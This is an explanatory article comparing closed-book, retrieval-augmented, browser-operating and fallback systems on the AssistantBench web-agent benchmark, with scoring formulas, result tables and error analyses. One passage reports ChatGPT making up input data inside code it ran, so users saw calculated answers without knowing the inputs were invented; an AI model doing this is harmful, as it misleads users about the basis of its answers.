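# Closed-book, retrieval-augmented and hybrid browsing pipelines as baselines for web agents

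## The systems compared and how their answers are scored

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on the internet for a person by running searches, opening pages and, in some designs, clicking and typing in a browser. Many tests give these agents questions with short, checkable answers and count the correct answers. The count means little by itself, because a language model trained on a large amount of web text may be able to answer without opening a page, and a single search may turn up what an agent would need thirty clicks to find.

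Researchers compare web agents with simpler systems, called baselines, by running both on the same questions. A *closed-book model* answers from what it learned in training, with no search or other tools. A *retrieval-augmented model* receives text from a search system before or while it answers. There are also hybrids, such as fallback pipelines, in which a closed-book model answers the questions that a browsing agent gives up on.

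Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) collected the 214 time-consuming web tasks in *AssistantBench* from 53 people. One task, which shows how the systems differ, is to find the lowest price at which a single-family house sold in Queen Anne, a neighborhood of Seattle, in January 2023. The reference answer is $1,010,000. A person could find this on a property site in a few minutes, but a model is unlikely to have memorized it.

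### Answering from memory

The closed-book model gets only the question and some instructions. In the AssistantBench version, the prompt has the model write intermediate thoughts and then a final answer, which can be left empty if the model finds none. A model might reason that Queen Anne is an expensive part of Seattle, that the cheapest detached house there probably sold for somewhat under $1 million, and that $850,000 (a number invented for illustration) is a fair figure. It does this without looking up any sales records, using only information learned in training, which stops at some date and is patchy for facts this local. Yoran and colleagues examined the closed-book errors on their 33 development tasks and attributed 85% of the wrong answers to invented facts and 15% to outdated ones.

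The term "closed-book" goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who must memorize the material before the exam. Roberts and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions with no accompanying documents. Its score on the trivia set TriviaQA rose from 23.8% with 220 million parameters to 42.3% with 11 billion. The closed-book baseline therefore depends on model size, since a larger model may answer from memory a question that a smaller one would have to search for.

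### Searching once and searching repeatedly

*Single-step retrieval* adds one search. The system sends the question, or a query made from it, to a search engine, then gives the model the top results and asks for an answer. The model can use those results along with its memory.

Yoran and colleagues show a real Google search for the Queen Anne question. The query "lowest price Single Family house sold Queen Anne January 2023" returned a housing-market summary with a median price of $1.0 million in April 2024. A model that relies on this snippet will answer $1.0 million, but that figure is the median for homes in general fifteen months later, not the lowest price for a single-family house in January 2023.

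The design comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their retriever turned the question into a vector, compared it with the vectors of 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia, and picked the closest. A second model then wrote the answer with a retrieved passage attached to the question. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the top passages z:

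p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Passages that match the question better therefore count for more. Later systems often skip the sum and paste all the results into one prompt.

In *multi-step retrieval*, each query can depend on the results of earlier searches. The model might first search for the city Queen Anne is in, then for house sales there in January 2023, then for the cheapest of them. If a search returns the April 2024 median, the model can rephrase the query to correct the date. AssistantBench allows ten searches, but its retrieval-augmented models see only the text that the search engine returns. No query can therefore reach a list of sales that appears only after someone sets a date filter. In AssistantBench's error analysis, failed retrieval accounted for 80% of these systems' errors. Half of the retrieval failures were irrelevant results, and in 38.5% the answer could be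 reached only through a web tool, such as a map.

Self-ask, from Ofir Press and colleagues, is one of two prompting methods that shaped multi-step retrieval. It addresses what they named the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the proportion of cases in which a model gets two steps right separately but fails on the question that chains them. The model writes out intermediate questions and answers them in turn. With search attached, each question becomes a query.

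The other method is ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. It can search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, against 29.4% when the model reasoned from memory. Search therefore didn't reduce the number of errors on this benchmark, but it did change their type. The researchers read samples of failures from both methods and found that hallucination caused 56% of failures from memory and none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating a step, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and searches that returned nothing useful caused 23%.

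### Reading pages and operating them

A *search agent* decides when to search, which pages to open and when to stop. It overlaps with multi-step retrieval, since both derive partly from ReAct, but in practice a search agent has a page-reading tool and a far larger budget. For example, in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark built on recent facts, the agent has one tool that returns up to ten search results and another that opens a page and summarizes what is relevant to a stated goal. It can take up to 250 steps before a prompt forces it to answer.

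For the Queen Anne question, such an agent could find a property site, open its page for the neighborhood and look for January 2023 sales in the text. This works if the page contains the number as text. If the site uses scripts to build the list after the visitor picks a date range, the page reader may return little more than a description of the site. *HyWe* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the page reader returned only the description of an online tool for making children's reward charts. The agent spent 26 steps on searches, reviews and archived copies before answering with a description of its own.

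A *browser-operating agent* interacts directly with web pages. On a property site, it would enter the neighborhood, switch from houses for sale to houses sold, filter for single-family homes and sales in January 2023, sort by price and read the first row. None of the other four systems can put the page in the state needed to answer the question. The AssistantBench agents repeatedly take a screenshot, describe the next action in words, match that description to an element in the page's code and act, with a limit of 30 steps.

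The agent may pick the wrong site, click the wrong element or crash, and Yoran and colleagues show one agent scrolling up and down the same page in a loop. Such failures usually produce no answer, and missing answers accounted for 80% of errors for one of their two agents and 97% for the other.

WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early system of this kind, is a version of GPT-3 trained to use a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase and quote a passage. It learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. A second model, trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers, picked the best of several attempts.

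### Scoring one answer

AssistantBench gives partial credit for numbers. With A the reference answer and A′ the system's answer, the score is

max{0, 1 − log(max(A, A′) / min(A, A′))}

and it reaches zero when the two differ by a factor of ten, which implies a base-ten logarithm. The $1.0 million that a model could copy from the wrong month's median then scores 0.996. The invented $850,000 scores 0.93, and even $2 million scores 0.70. On a question like this, the rule hardly separates finding the price from knowing roughly what houses in Seattle cost.

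*Exact match* is stricter. It gives 1 for the reference answer and 0 for anything else, so all three of those answers score zero. It has the opposite weakness, since it can reject correct answers. Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 answers that scored zero on exact match and found that only 62% were wrong. Some of the others differed only in phrasing or gave a correct answer missing from the reference list. LiveBrowseComp instead uses a language model as judge, with instructions to accept abbreviations and aliases but reject imprecise answers.

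### From single answers to a ranking

A system can also *abstain*, meaning it returns no answer. *Answer rate* is the share of questions a system answers. *Precision* is its average score on only the questions it answers. *Accuracy* is its average score on all questions, with abstentions scored zero.

If a system answers M of N questions and earns a total score of S, its answer rate is M/N and its precision is S/M. Abstentions add nothing to S, so the system's accuracy is S/N, the product of answer rate and precision. The table illustrates this with two invented systems on 100 questions. Its last column gives the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, a measure from *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual memory that calls precision "correct given attempted".

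| System | Answer rate | Precision | Accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent guesser | 90% | 25% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Cautious system | 30% | 60% | 18.0% | 27.7% |

The guesser scores highest on accuracy, though three quarters of its answers are wrong, while the cautious system scores highest on precision and the harmonic mean. Which ranking is more useful depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked. Precision can also overstate the ability of a system that chooses which questions to answer, since the 30 questions the cautious system answered may well be the easy ones.

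*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, because an abstention always scores zero while a guess may score one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for either answering correctly or expressing uncertainty. Afterwards the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, and its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But because it answered only 44.8% of the questions, its accuracy over all of them was 18.0% (44.8% × 40.2%), compared with close to 22% for the original model, which rarely abstained. Ranking by accuracy therefore places the trained model below the original, even though its answers are more reliable.

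Many tests run each question several times, because the same model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. *avg@4* is the share of questions solved per try, averaged over four tries. *pass@4* is the share of questions solved in at least one of the four tries. If a system solves one of four questions on every try, another only once and the other two never, its avg@4 is 5/16, or 31%, and its pass@4 is 2/4, or 50%. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between the two scores reveals solutions that a system can produce but does not produce consistently.

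When a question has more than four runs, a standard formula estimates its pass@4. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) traces this formula to a 2021 paper by Chen. If c of m runs succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(m−c, 4)/C(m, 4), where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of m. For example, two successes in ten runs give 1 − 70/210, or 67%.

pass@4 is generous to guessing. A system with an independent 10% chance on each try has a pass@4 of 34%, yet a user who saw the four answers would have no way to tell which was right. It is a reasonable measure of what a model has in memory somewhere, and a poor one of how far to trust a single reply.

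### What a baseline is for

If a model scores 20% on a set of questions closed-book, 28% with search results, and 35% with search and a browser, then memory supplies 20 points, search adds 8, and the browser adds 7. Separating these contributions is the main reason to run baselines, since the 35% alone could come from a model that browses well or from one that already knew most of the answers.

Subtracting a closed-book score from a retrieval score measures the value of retrieval only if everything else, including the model, stays the same. Lewis and colleagues reported 44.5% for their retrieval system on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, against 34.5% for closed-book T5. That ten-point difference doesn't isolate the value of retrieval, because the closed-book model had 11 billion parameters and the model that wrote the retrieval system's answers had 400 million. *NanoKnow*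 (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same small models with and without a passage containing the answer. Every model improved with the passage, though the relative improvement shrank on average as the models grew. Because the passage always contained the answer, this measures what perfect retrieval would add, and a real search engine won't always find such a passage.

Prompts are harder to hold fixed, because a model with tools needs instructions for using them. The rule about guessing can stay the same, but often doesn't. In AssistantBench, the retrieval prompt tells the model to return an empty answer if it is unsure, while the closed-book prompt mentions only the case where it finds no answer. Some of the difference in accuracy could therefore come from how willing the model is to answer. In LiveBrowseComp, the closed-book prompt calls for a "best educated guess", while the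 default search prompt warns against unsupported speculation. That would tend to raise the closed-book score and shrink the apparent gain from search. Cai and colleagues ran one base model with search tools only, with a browser only and with both, but used a different prompt for each mode.

Even in a clean comparison, subtracting one score from another gives only the net change. A rise from 20 correct answers to 28 could mean eight new correct answers, or fourteen new ones and six lost because misleading search results led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The model can also still answer from memory when it has search. Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Measuring what browsing adds to search also requires that the browsing agent keep the search tool. Otherwise,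 the difference in scores measures the effect of replacing one tool with another.

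## AssistantBench: the systems side by side

Yoran and colleagues presented AssistantBench in November 2024 at the language-processing conference EMNLP. Of the six basic systems they compared, a closed-book model scored highest, ahead of the models that could search and the agents that could operate a browser. The scores are now out of date. The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, and *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, has since recorded 38.8% for a browsing agent, well above any score in the original study. But the study's tables are detailed enough to work out why the systems ranked as they did.

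### Where the tasks came from

The researchers first asked one another and people they knew for web searches that had recently taken them several minutes. They sent a survey to 20 people and received 128 tasks. They threw out 56, including a request for the cheapest ticket to *The Lion King* for that night, whose answer would be out of date by the next day, and a request for free venues in Barcelona with Gaudí statues, which has too many possible answers to mark automatically. That left 72 tasks from 18 people.

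Two crowdworkers then used these tasks as templates. One of the original tasks asks for the Daniel Craig film with the highest IMDB rating among those that run under 150 minutes and are on Netflix in the US. Changing the actor, the running time and the streaming service gives a new task, such as finding the best-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours on Vudu. The crowdworkers added 102 tasks, spending 20 to 30 minutes on each and earning $7 per task. Finally, 35 specialists in fields such as biology, geography and the visual arts contributed tasks from their own work. The expert set has 42 tasks, including two from the first round that needed specialist knowledge.

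The answers to the 214 tasks are spread over more than 525 pages on 258 websites. The researchers checked every task by hand and often added a date to keep the answer from changing, but only 43.5% of the tasks have a date that fixes the answer permanently. Another 41.1% concern things like business details, which were unlikely to change within a year but could change later.

AssistantBench has 33 development tasks and 181 test tasks. The error analysis covers only the development tasks, none of which came from the expert set, so it doesn't show how the systems fail on specialist questions.

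### Six systems

The two closed-book systems differ only in their prompts. The zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while the one-shot prompt adds a worked example of the self-ask method without a search engine. The example question is which of the Beckhams has more Instagram followers. The model generates a follow-up question about who the Beckhams are, gives their follower counts from memory (32.8 million for Victoria and 87.1 million for David), and answers David.

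The retrieval system also has zero-shot and one-shot versions. The zero-shot version uses Google as a tool, as in ReAct, and the one-shot version is given the Beckham example with a search after each intermediate question. Both can search up to ten times, so the study has no system limited to one search, and its results don't show how much the first search adds compared with later ones.

SeeAct, from Boyuan Zheng and colleagues, is an agent that operates a browser using screenshots. Yoran and colleagues built the sixth system, SPA (See-Plan-Act), by adding a planning step and a memory buffer to SeeAct.

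One of the tasks shows why an agent might need them. It asks which gyms within 200 meters of Tompkins Square Park in New York have fitness classes before 7 a.m. A person would find the nearby gyms on a map, then open each gym's website and look for a schedule. An agent that does the same has to remember the gyms' names after the map is off the screen and keep track of which gyms it has already checked.

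SPA calls the model twice at every step. In the first call, the model receives a screenshot and its past actions, plan and notes. It identifies the current page and judges whether the last action succeeded. It writes down any information on the page that helps with the task, such as the gyms' names, or records that there is nothing new. These notes are the memory buffer, which the program passes to later steps. The model also rewrites its plan, for example to drop a gym whose first class starts at eight, and describes the next action in words. In the second call, the model gets the page's buttons, links and text boxes as a multiple-choice question and picks the one that matches its description. If none matches, it can scroll, go to another address or search Google.

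SPA also adds three actions for working on the open web: returning to the previous page, opening a given address and entering a query directly into a search engine. Because SPA differs from SeeAct in its planning, memory and actions, comparing the two can't show which of these changes helped.

### Results on the test tasks

The table gives the GPT-4-Turbo results on the 181 test tasks, with the average cost of running each system on one task.

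| System | Accuracy | Answer rate | Precision | Exact match | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, zero-shot | 16.5% | 53.6% | 30.7% | 6.1% | $0.006 |
| Closed-book, one-shot | 22.2% | 89.5% | 24.8% | 8.3% | $0.007 |
| Retrieval, zero-shot | 11.8% | 60.2% | 19.5% | 5.5% | $0.049 |
| Retrieval, one-shot | 10.7% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 3.9% | $0.069 |
| SeeAct | 4.1% | 15.5% | 26.3% | 2.2% | about $2 |
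| SPA | 11.1% | 35.9% | 30.9% | 5.5% | about $2 |

The one-shot closed-book model was twice as accurate as SPA at about 1/300 of the cost. Only fallback pipelines were more accurate, and the best of them reached 25.2% by giving the tasks SPA left unanswered to that same closed-book model.

Each system got few tasks completely right, which is hard to see from the percentages. The one-shot closed-book model answered 162 of the 181 tasks and matched the reference exactly on 15. SPA answered 65 and matched it on 10, and SeeAct answered 28 and matched it on 4. At the prices in the table, one pass over the test set costs a little over $1 with a closed-book model and about $380 with a browsing agent. Because of the cost, the researchers ran each system only once, so a difference of a few exact answers could easily disappear in a second run.

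AssistantBench repeated part of the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the same period. As a one-shot closed-book model, Claude reached 21.7% accuracy, almost the same as GPT-4-Turbo, but it answered less often (76.3%) and with higher precision (28.5%). SPA again beat SeeAct, this time by ten points. The Claude table covers only closed-book models and fallback pipelines, so it supports the finding that a model of that generation could score about 22% from memory, but not that answering from memory beats searching.

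### Why memory scored highest

SPA's answers were better on average than the one-shot closed-book model's, so its lower accuracy comes entirely from answering far fewer tasks. If SPA had kept its precision of 30.9% while answering 89.5% of the tasks, its accuracy would have been 27.7%, the highest in the study. That figure is probably too high, since the tasks SPA gave up on are likely to be harder than the ones it finished.

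The answer rate explains less of the retrieval systems' deficit. The same calculation raises the one-shot retrieval model's score from 10.7% to 20.0%, which closes most of the gap to the closed-book score of 22.2%. It raises the zero-shot model's score from 11.8% to only 17.5%, because that model's answers were also the least precise of the six.

Answering more often raises accuracy only if the extra answers get some credit, which is likely on AssistantBench because it gives partial credit for numerical answers. A guess of $800,000 for the Queen Anne house is $210,000 too low but still scores 0.90, or 0.77 if the scorer uses natural logarithms instead of base ten.

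Answers with several parts also earn partial credit. One task asks for the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Hartford, Connecticut, to Colombia, and the reference answer is the US Postal Service at $41.75. The scorer marks the carrier and the price separately and combines the two. A model that guessed FedEx at $35 without looking up the price would get 0 for the carrier and 0.92 for the price (using base-ten logarithms), for an overall score of 0.46.

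For text, the score depends on how many words the answer shares with the reference, so it can penalize correct answers and reward wrong ones. The reference answer to the Daniel Craig question is "Glass Onion: A Knives Out Mystery". A model that answered "Glass Onion" would have the right film but get only a little over half the credit. A model that answered "Knives Out", a different Daniel Craig film, would get the same score because it also matches two words of the title.

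If each task is worth one point, partial credit accounts for about 15 of the 20 points by which the one-shot closed-book model leads SPA on the test set. The leaderboard code on Hugging Face counts an exact match only when a task's score is 1. By that rule, the closed-book model earned about 40 points, 15 from exact matches and 25 from partial credit, while SPA earned about 20, 10 from each. Some of the partial credit went to correct answers with different wording, but much of the closed-book lead probably comes from near misses. On exact matches alone, the closed-book model leads by only five tasks.

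The prompts also affected how often the models answered. Adding the Beckham example to the closed-book prompt raised the answer rate from 53.6% to 89.5%, although the example added no information about the tasks. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points and precision fell by 5.9. If the original answers' scores stayed the same, the 65 extra answers scored about 0.16 on average, roughly half the average for the original answers. They still raised accuracy because abstaining scores zero. The example may have encouraged guessing, since it shows the model stating follower counts from memory without any sign of doubt.

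In the retrieval systems, the same example lowered the answer rate from 60.2% to 48.1%. Unlike the closed-book prompt, the retrieval prompt tells the model to return nothing if it is unsure. But it also allows the model to use its own knowledge when a search fails, so it doesn't forbid guessing. SPA's prompt is stricter about evidence and tells the model to make sure that the information it notes can be understood from the webpage. An agent that follows this rule has no answer to submit if it never reaches the right page.

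A later rerun suggests how much prompt wording can matter. In March 2025, the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted on a UK government page, ran the closed-book and retrieval systems on the 33 development tasks, using the same version of GPT-4-Turbo as the original study but different prompts. The zero-shot closed-book model answered 84.8% of the tasks, up from 41.2% in the original study, and its accuracy rose from 15.3% to 26.5%. The zero-shot retrieval model's accuracy only went from 15.0% to 15.7%, so the gap between the two systems grew from 0.3 points to 10.8. The maintainers attributed the higher closed-book answer rate to their prompts, though they didn't investigate it thoroughly, and on 33 tasks a handful of answers can move a score by several points.

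### A check on Wikipedia questions

Yoran and colleagues also ran the same systems on questions from FanOutQA, which makes it possible to test this explanation. FanOutQA, by Andrew Zhu and colleagues, contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, such as the total number of employees at the world's five largest banks. Yoran and colleagues kept questions whose answers are sets of labeled values, such as a list of countries with their rankings, and removed those that the one-shot closed-book model could already answer. The main text describes the removed questions as ones the model answered perfectly, but the appendix gives a stricter cutoff, a score above 0.5. Removing ambiguous and outdated questions as well left 31.

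The filter guarantees that the one-shot closed-book model has no exact matches on these 31 tasks, so its accuracy comes entirely from partial credit. It answered every task and had an accuracy of 40.9%, the highest of the six systems. SPA had an accuracy of 30.0% and was the only system with any exact matches, which it got on three tasks (9.7%).

SPA again scores lower because it answered fewer tasks, 61.3% of them. Its precision was 48.9%, so its answers were better on average than the closed-book model's. SPA returned a complete and correct table of figures three times and the closed-book model never did, yet the closed-book model scores almost eleven points higher on the main metric.

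Reluctance to answer can't explain why the zero-shot retrieval model was less accurate than the zero-shot closed-book model. Both answered 93.5% of the tasks, but the retrieval model's accuracy was 9.6%, against 34.8% for the closed-book model, even though the researchers had directed every query to Wikipedia, where all the answers are. The gap suggests that short search results led the retrieval model to replace reasonable guesses with poor ones. The one-shot retrieval model did better, at 27.3%, so the prompt seems to affect how well the model uses search results as well as how often it answers.

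### How each system failed

The researchers also examined the systems' errors on the development tasks. Invented facts caused 85% of the closed-book model's wrong answers, which could still look carefully worked out. One task asks how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Children's Museum by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The model began calculating this from prices of $12 for an adult ticket, $12 for a child ticket and $135 for a family pass, all of which Yoran and colleagues marked as invented. The outdated answers could be just as plausible. On the Daniel Craig question, the model chose *Casino Royale*, which was no longer on Netflix.

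When the closed-book models abstained, they suggested a plan for finding the answer about 90% of the time, but they lacked a way to carry it out.

Failed retrieval caused 80% of the retrieval systems' errors, and these failures were of three kinds:

- **Irrelevant results (50%).** The Queen Anne query, which returned a median price from the wrong year, is one example.
- **Information that requires a web tool (38.5%).** For the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia, Google returned a list of the "best 10 bars" nearby, and none of them was the closest. Finding the closest one requires a map.
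- **Partial information (11.5%).** For the chance of rain in Seattle in the first week of September, based on the years 2020 to 2023, the search returned a snippet about rainfall in 2023. The full page may hold enough data, but the model could see only the snippet.

These failures need different fixes. A better search engine or better queries could fix many of the irrelevant results, and a tool that opens pages could fill in the partial ones. Only the tool-related failures, about 31% of the retrieval systems' errors, clearly require something like a browser-operating agent. In the remaining 20% of errors, the model failed to use good results or pursued an unproductive line of questions.

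ChatGPT had similar problems. With web search and code execution turned on, it got more than 90% of the development tasks wrong. Most of these errors came from relying too heavily on search results. In about 15% of cases, the model made up data in the code it ran, so the user saw a calculated answer without seeing that the inputs were invented.

The browsing agents mostly failed before they had an answer to give. The table shows the causes of their errors.

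| Cause of error | SeeAct | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation: the agent takes a route that won't reach the answer | 63.6% | 36.7% |
| Grounding: it can't click or recognize part of a page | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Technical fault | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| It sees the answer but doesn't return it | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| It returns a wrong answer | 3.0% | 20.0% |

These shares are consistent with 33 errors for SeeAct, one for every development task, and 30 for SPA. If those totals are right, SPA cut navigation errors from 21 to 11, but wrong answers rose from one to six. Planning and memory may have helped the agent reach more pages and finish more tasks, but it didn't always finish with the right answer.

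Longer runs didn't help either. On the test tasks, both agents were most accurate in runs of about ten steps, and their accuracy was close to zero in runs of fewer than five steps or more than 15. The 30-step limit probably prevented few correct answers, because most of the long runs had already gone wrong.

If navigation is the main obstacle, an agent should do better when it has only one page to find. The expert tasks partly test this, since 70% of them have an answer on a single page, compared with 20% of the others. SeeAct scored 9.7% on the expert tasks, higher than its 2.9% on the original tasks and 1.9% on the crowdworker tasks. SPA scored 7.6% on the expert tasks, lower than its 12.9% on the original tasks. It answered more of the expert tasks (45.2%, compared with 36.2%), but its precision was lower (16.9%, compared with 40.4%). Specialist websites may be easier to reach than to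 read correctly, although this is based on about 19 SPA answers to the 42 expert tasks.

### Tasks that memory can't answer

Yoran and colleagues also sorted the test tasks by difficulty, using the one-shot closed-book scores of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A task is easy if both models scored at least 0.5, medium if only one did, and hard if neither did. Nearly two thirds of the tasks are hard. The table shows each system's accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo.

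| System | Easy (9 tasks) | Medium (56 tasks) | Hard (116 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, zero-shot | 51.2% | 40.2% | 2.3% |
| Closed-book, one-shot | 82.1% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Retrieval, zero-shot | 50.2% | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| Retrieval, one-shot | 80.0% | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| SeeAct | 28.9% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| SPA | 29.5% | 12.3% | 9.1% |

The order changes on the hard tasks, where SPA comes first and both retrieval systems score higher than both closed-book systems. SPA earned more than half of its total score on these tasks, compared with about an eighth for the one-shot closed-book model.

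The 4.2% and 9.1% are not a fair comparison of memory and browsing, because the definition of "hard" depends on closed-book failure. A task on which the one-shot closed-book model did well can't be in the hard group, so the sorting partly explains the model's low score there and its high scores on the easy and medium tasks. If the model ran again, it would probably do somewhat better on the hard tasks and somewhat worse on the easy ones, since some of its original successes and failures were due to luck.

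Comparing SPA with the retrieval systems is fairer, because none of their scores were used to sort the tasks by difficulty. SPA leads the zero-shot retrieval model by 2.9 percentage points on the hard tasks, equivalent to about three and a half fully correct answers. This is weak evidence from a single run, but it is consistent with some answers being available only to a system that can interact with a web page.

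On the medium tasks, the one-shot closed-book model scored 49.9%, while the same model with search scored 10.5%. The way the tasks were sorted inflates the closed-book figure, but it doesn't explain why the model so rarely gave a good answer with search when it often could from memory. Irrelevant results may have misled it, or the instruction to return nothing when unsure may have stopped it from answering.

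The sorting also affects the use of the hard tasks as a separate benchmark, a use Yoran and colleagues intended the difficulty labels to allow. Removing questions that a model can answer from memory makes a better test of browsing, since points scored on the rest are more likely to come from the web. But the closed-book score on the hard tasks then no longer measures how much of the original benchmark a model could answer from memory, and a newer model may answer from memory questions that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

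## Falling back from a browsing agent to a closed-book model

A browsing agent that gets lost usually returns no answer, so a second system can answer instead. Yoran and colleagues built four such pipelines for AssistantBench. Each keeps any answer the first system gives, right or wrong, and sends the question to the one-shot closed-book model (CB) if the first system abstains. For example, SPA→CB runs SPA first and falls back to CB.

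The closed-book model receives nothing that the agent found. If SPA notes the names of three gyms near Tompkins Square Park but crashes before opening their websites, the closed-book model starts again from the question and has to recall both the gyms and their class times.

The systems that run before the fallback abstain for different reasons. A retrieval system may abstain because the model is unsure, while SPA mostly abstains because browsing failed. SeeAct doesn't produce final answers, so the researchers extracted answers by hand from the model's written thoughts.

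With GPT-4-Turbo on the 181 test tasks, SPA→CB reached 25.2% accuracy and SeeAct→CB 23.4%, compared with 22.2% for the closed-book model alone. The two retrieval pipelines scored lower than all three, at 18.7% for zero-shot and 19.5% for one-shot. SeeAct→CB outperformed them even though SeeAct's own accuracy was only 4.1%.

### When a fallback raises the score

Let r be the first system's answer rate and p its precision. Let b be the score the closed-book model would get on the questions that the first system answered, with its abstentions counted as zero. On all the other questions, the pipeline gives the same answers as the closed-book model would alone. The two can therefore differ only on the questions the first system answered:

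gain over the closed-book model alone = r × (p − b)

A pipeline that falls back from a browsing agent to a closed-book model beats the closed-book model alone only if the agent is more accurate than that model on the questions the agent chooses to answer. The agent's accuracy over the whole benchmark doesn't matter, so SeeAct can help even though it answers few questions.

The study doesn't report b, but b follows from its other figures. SPA scored 11.1 points of accuracy on the 35.9% of tasks it answered. SPA→CB beat the closed-book model by 3.0 points, so the closed-book model must have scored 8.1 points on those tasks, an average score of 22.6%. The table shows this calculation for all four pipelines. The calculation assumes that the pipelines reused the closed-book model's answers from its single run. It also derives precision from the rounded accuracy and answer rate, so some precision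 values differ slightly from the published ones.

| Pipeline | First system's answer rate | First system's precision | Closed-book score on the same tasks (derived) | Gain over closed-book alone (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA→CB | 35.9% | 30.9% | 22.6% | +3.0 |
| SeeAct→CB | 15.5% | 26.5% | 18.7% | +1.2 |
| Zero-shot retrieval→CB | 60.2% | 19.6% | 25.4% | −3.5 |
| One-shot retrieval→CB | 48.1% | 22.2% | 27.9% | −2.7 |

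Trying the one-shot retrieval model first made the pipeline less accurate than the closed-book model alone, because the retrieval model tended to answer tasks on which the closed-book model also did better. Its precision was 22.2%, while the closed-book model would have scored 27.9% on the same tasks. The closed-book model scored about 17% on the tasks the retrieval model left unanswered, and 22.2% on the whole test set. The two models therefore have to be compared on the same questions, since comparing the retrieval model's precision with the closed-book model's overall accuracy would show no difference.

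SPA's abstentions show no such pattern. The closed-book model scored about 22.6% on the tasks SPA answered and 22.0% on the rest. This fits the error analysis, since a crash or a navigation error has little to do with whether the closed-book model can answer from memory.

Exact matches also rank agents above retrieval, though the numbers are small. SPA answered 65 tasks and exactly matched the reference on 10 of them, while the closed-book model did so on 7 of the same 65. The zero-shot retrieval model answered 109 tasks and had 10 exact matches, compared with 13 for the closed-book model on those tasks.

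Most of SPA→CB's accuracy still comes from memory, with the closed-book model supplying 14.1 of its 25.2 points. Abstentions score zero, so adding a fallback can't lower a system's accuracy, and the rise from SPA's 11.1% to the pipeline's 25.2% isn't evidence that the agent browses well. Only the 3.0-point gain over the closed-book model reflects browsing.

That gain is concentrated in the hard tasks, where SPA→CB scored 12.4% and the closed-book model 4.2%. On the medium tasks, SPA→CB scored about seven points lower than the closed-book model. It gained the equivalent of about nine and a half correct answers on the hard tasks and lost about four on the medium ones. Sorting the tasks by closed-book scores exaggerates both changes. Even the two retrieval pipelines, which scored below the closed-book model overall, beat it on the hard tasks.

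### How firm the result is

A gain of 3.0 points on 181 tasks equals about five and a half correct answers, and it comes entirely from the 65 tasks SPA answered. If the difference between SPA's score and the closed-book score has a standard deviation of 0.45 across those tasks (an assumed value, since the study gives only averages), the gain has a standard error of about 2 points. A different sample of similar tasks could then easily have produced no gain. By the same calculation, the zero-shot retrieval pipeline's loss of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.6. Neither estimate includes the variation between runs.

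Yoran and colleagues also ran the pipelines with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on the 33 development tasks. The preprint's Claude table covers all ten systems and lists the closed-book model at 21.9%, compared with 21.7% in another version. The table below shows each pipeline's gain or loss relative to the closed-book model in the same setting.

| Pipeline | GPT-4-Turbo, test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, test | GPT-4-Turbo, development |
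|---|---|---|---|
| SPA→CB | +3.0 | +4.5 | +5.6 |
| SeeAct→CB | +1.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Zero-shot retrieval→CB | −3.5 | +0.6 | +4.4 |
| One-shot retrieval→CB | −2.7 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

SPA→CB ranks first in all three settings, but the finding that retrieval lowers accuracy is less consistent. With Claude, the retrieval pipelines roughly match the closed-book model, and on the development tasks both beat it, one by 4.4 points. That gap is only about one and a half correct answers out of 33, but it is enough to rule out a general claim that searching before falling back to memory lowers accuracy.

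Part of the difference between the two models may come from how selectively they answer. The zero-shot retrieval system answered 60.2% of the test tasks with GPT-4-Turbo, at 19.5% precision, and 43.1% with Claude, at 26.7% precision. The closed-book score on the answered tasks was about 25% in both cases, so replacing closed-book answers with Claude's retrieval answers did not lower the score.

The best evidence for SPA comes from Claude's exact matches. SPA→CB matched the reference on 25 test tasks, while the closed-book model matched it on 12. The whole difference comes from the 62 tasks that SPA answered, where SPA had 16 exact matches and the closed-book model had 3. Even if SPA missed all three tasks that the closed-book model matched, it would have won 16 tasks and lost 3. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.4% under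 a sign test. However, exact match also rewards wording, so an agent that copies a name from a web page may match the reference more often than a model that recalls the same name in a different form.

### The price in wrong answers

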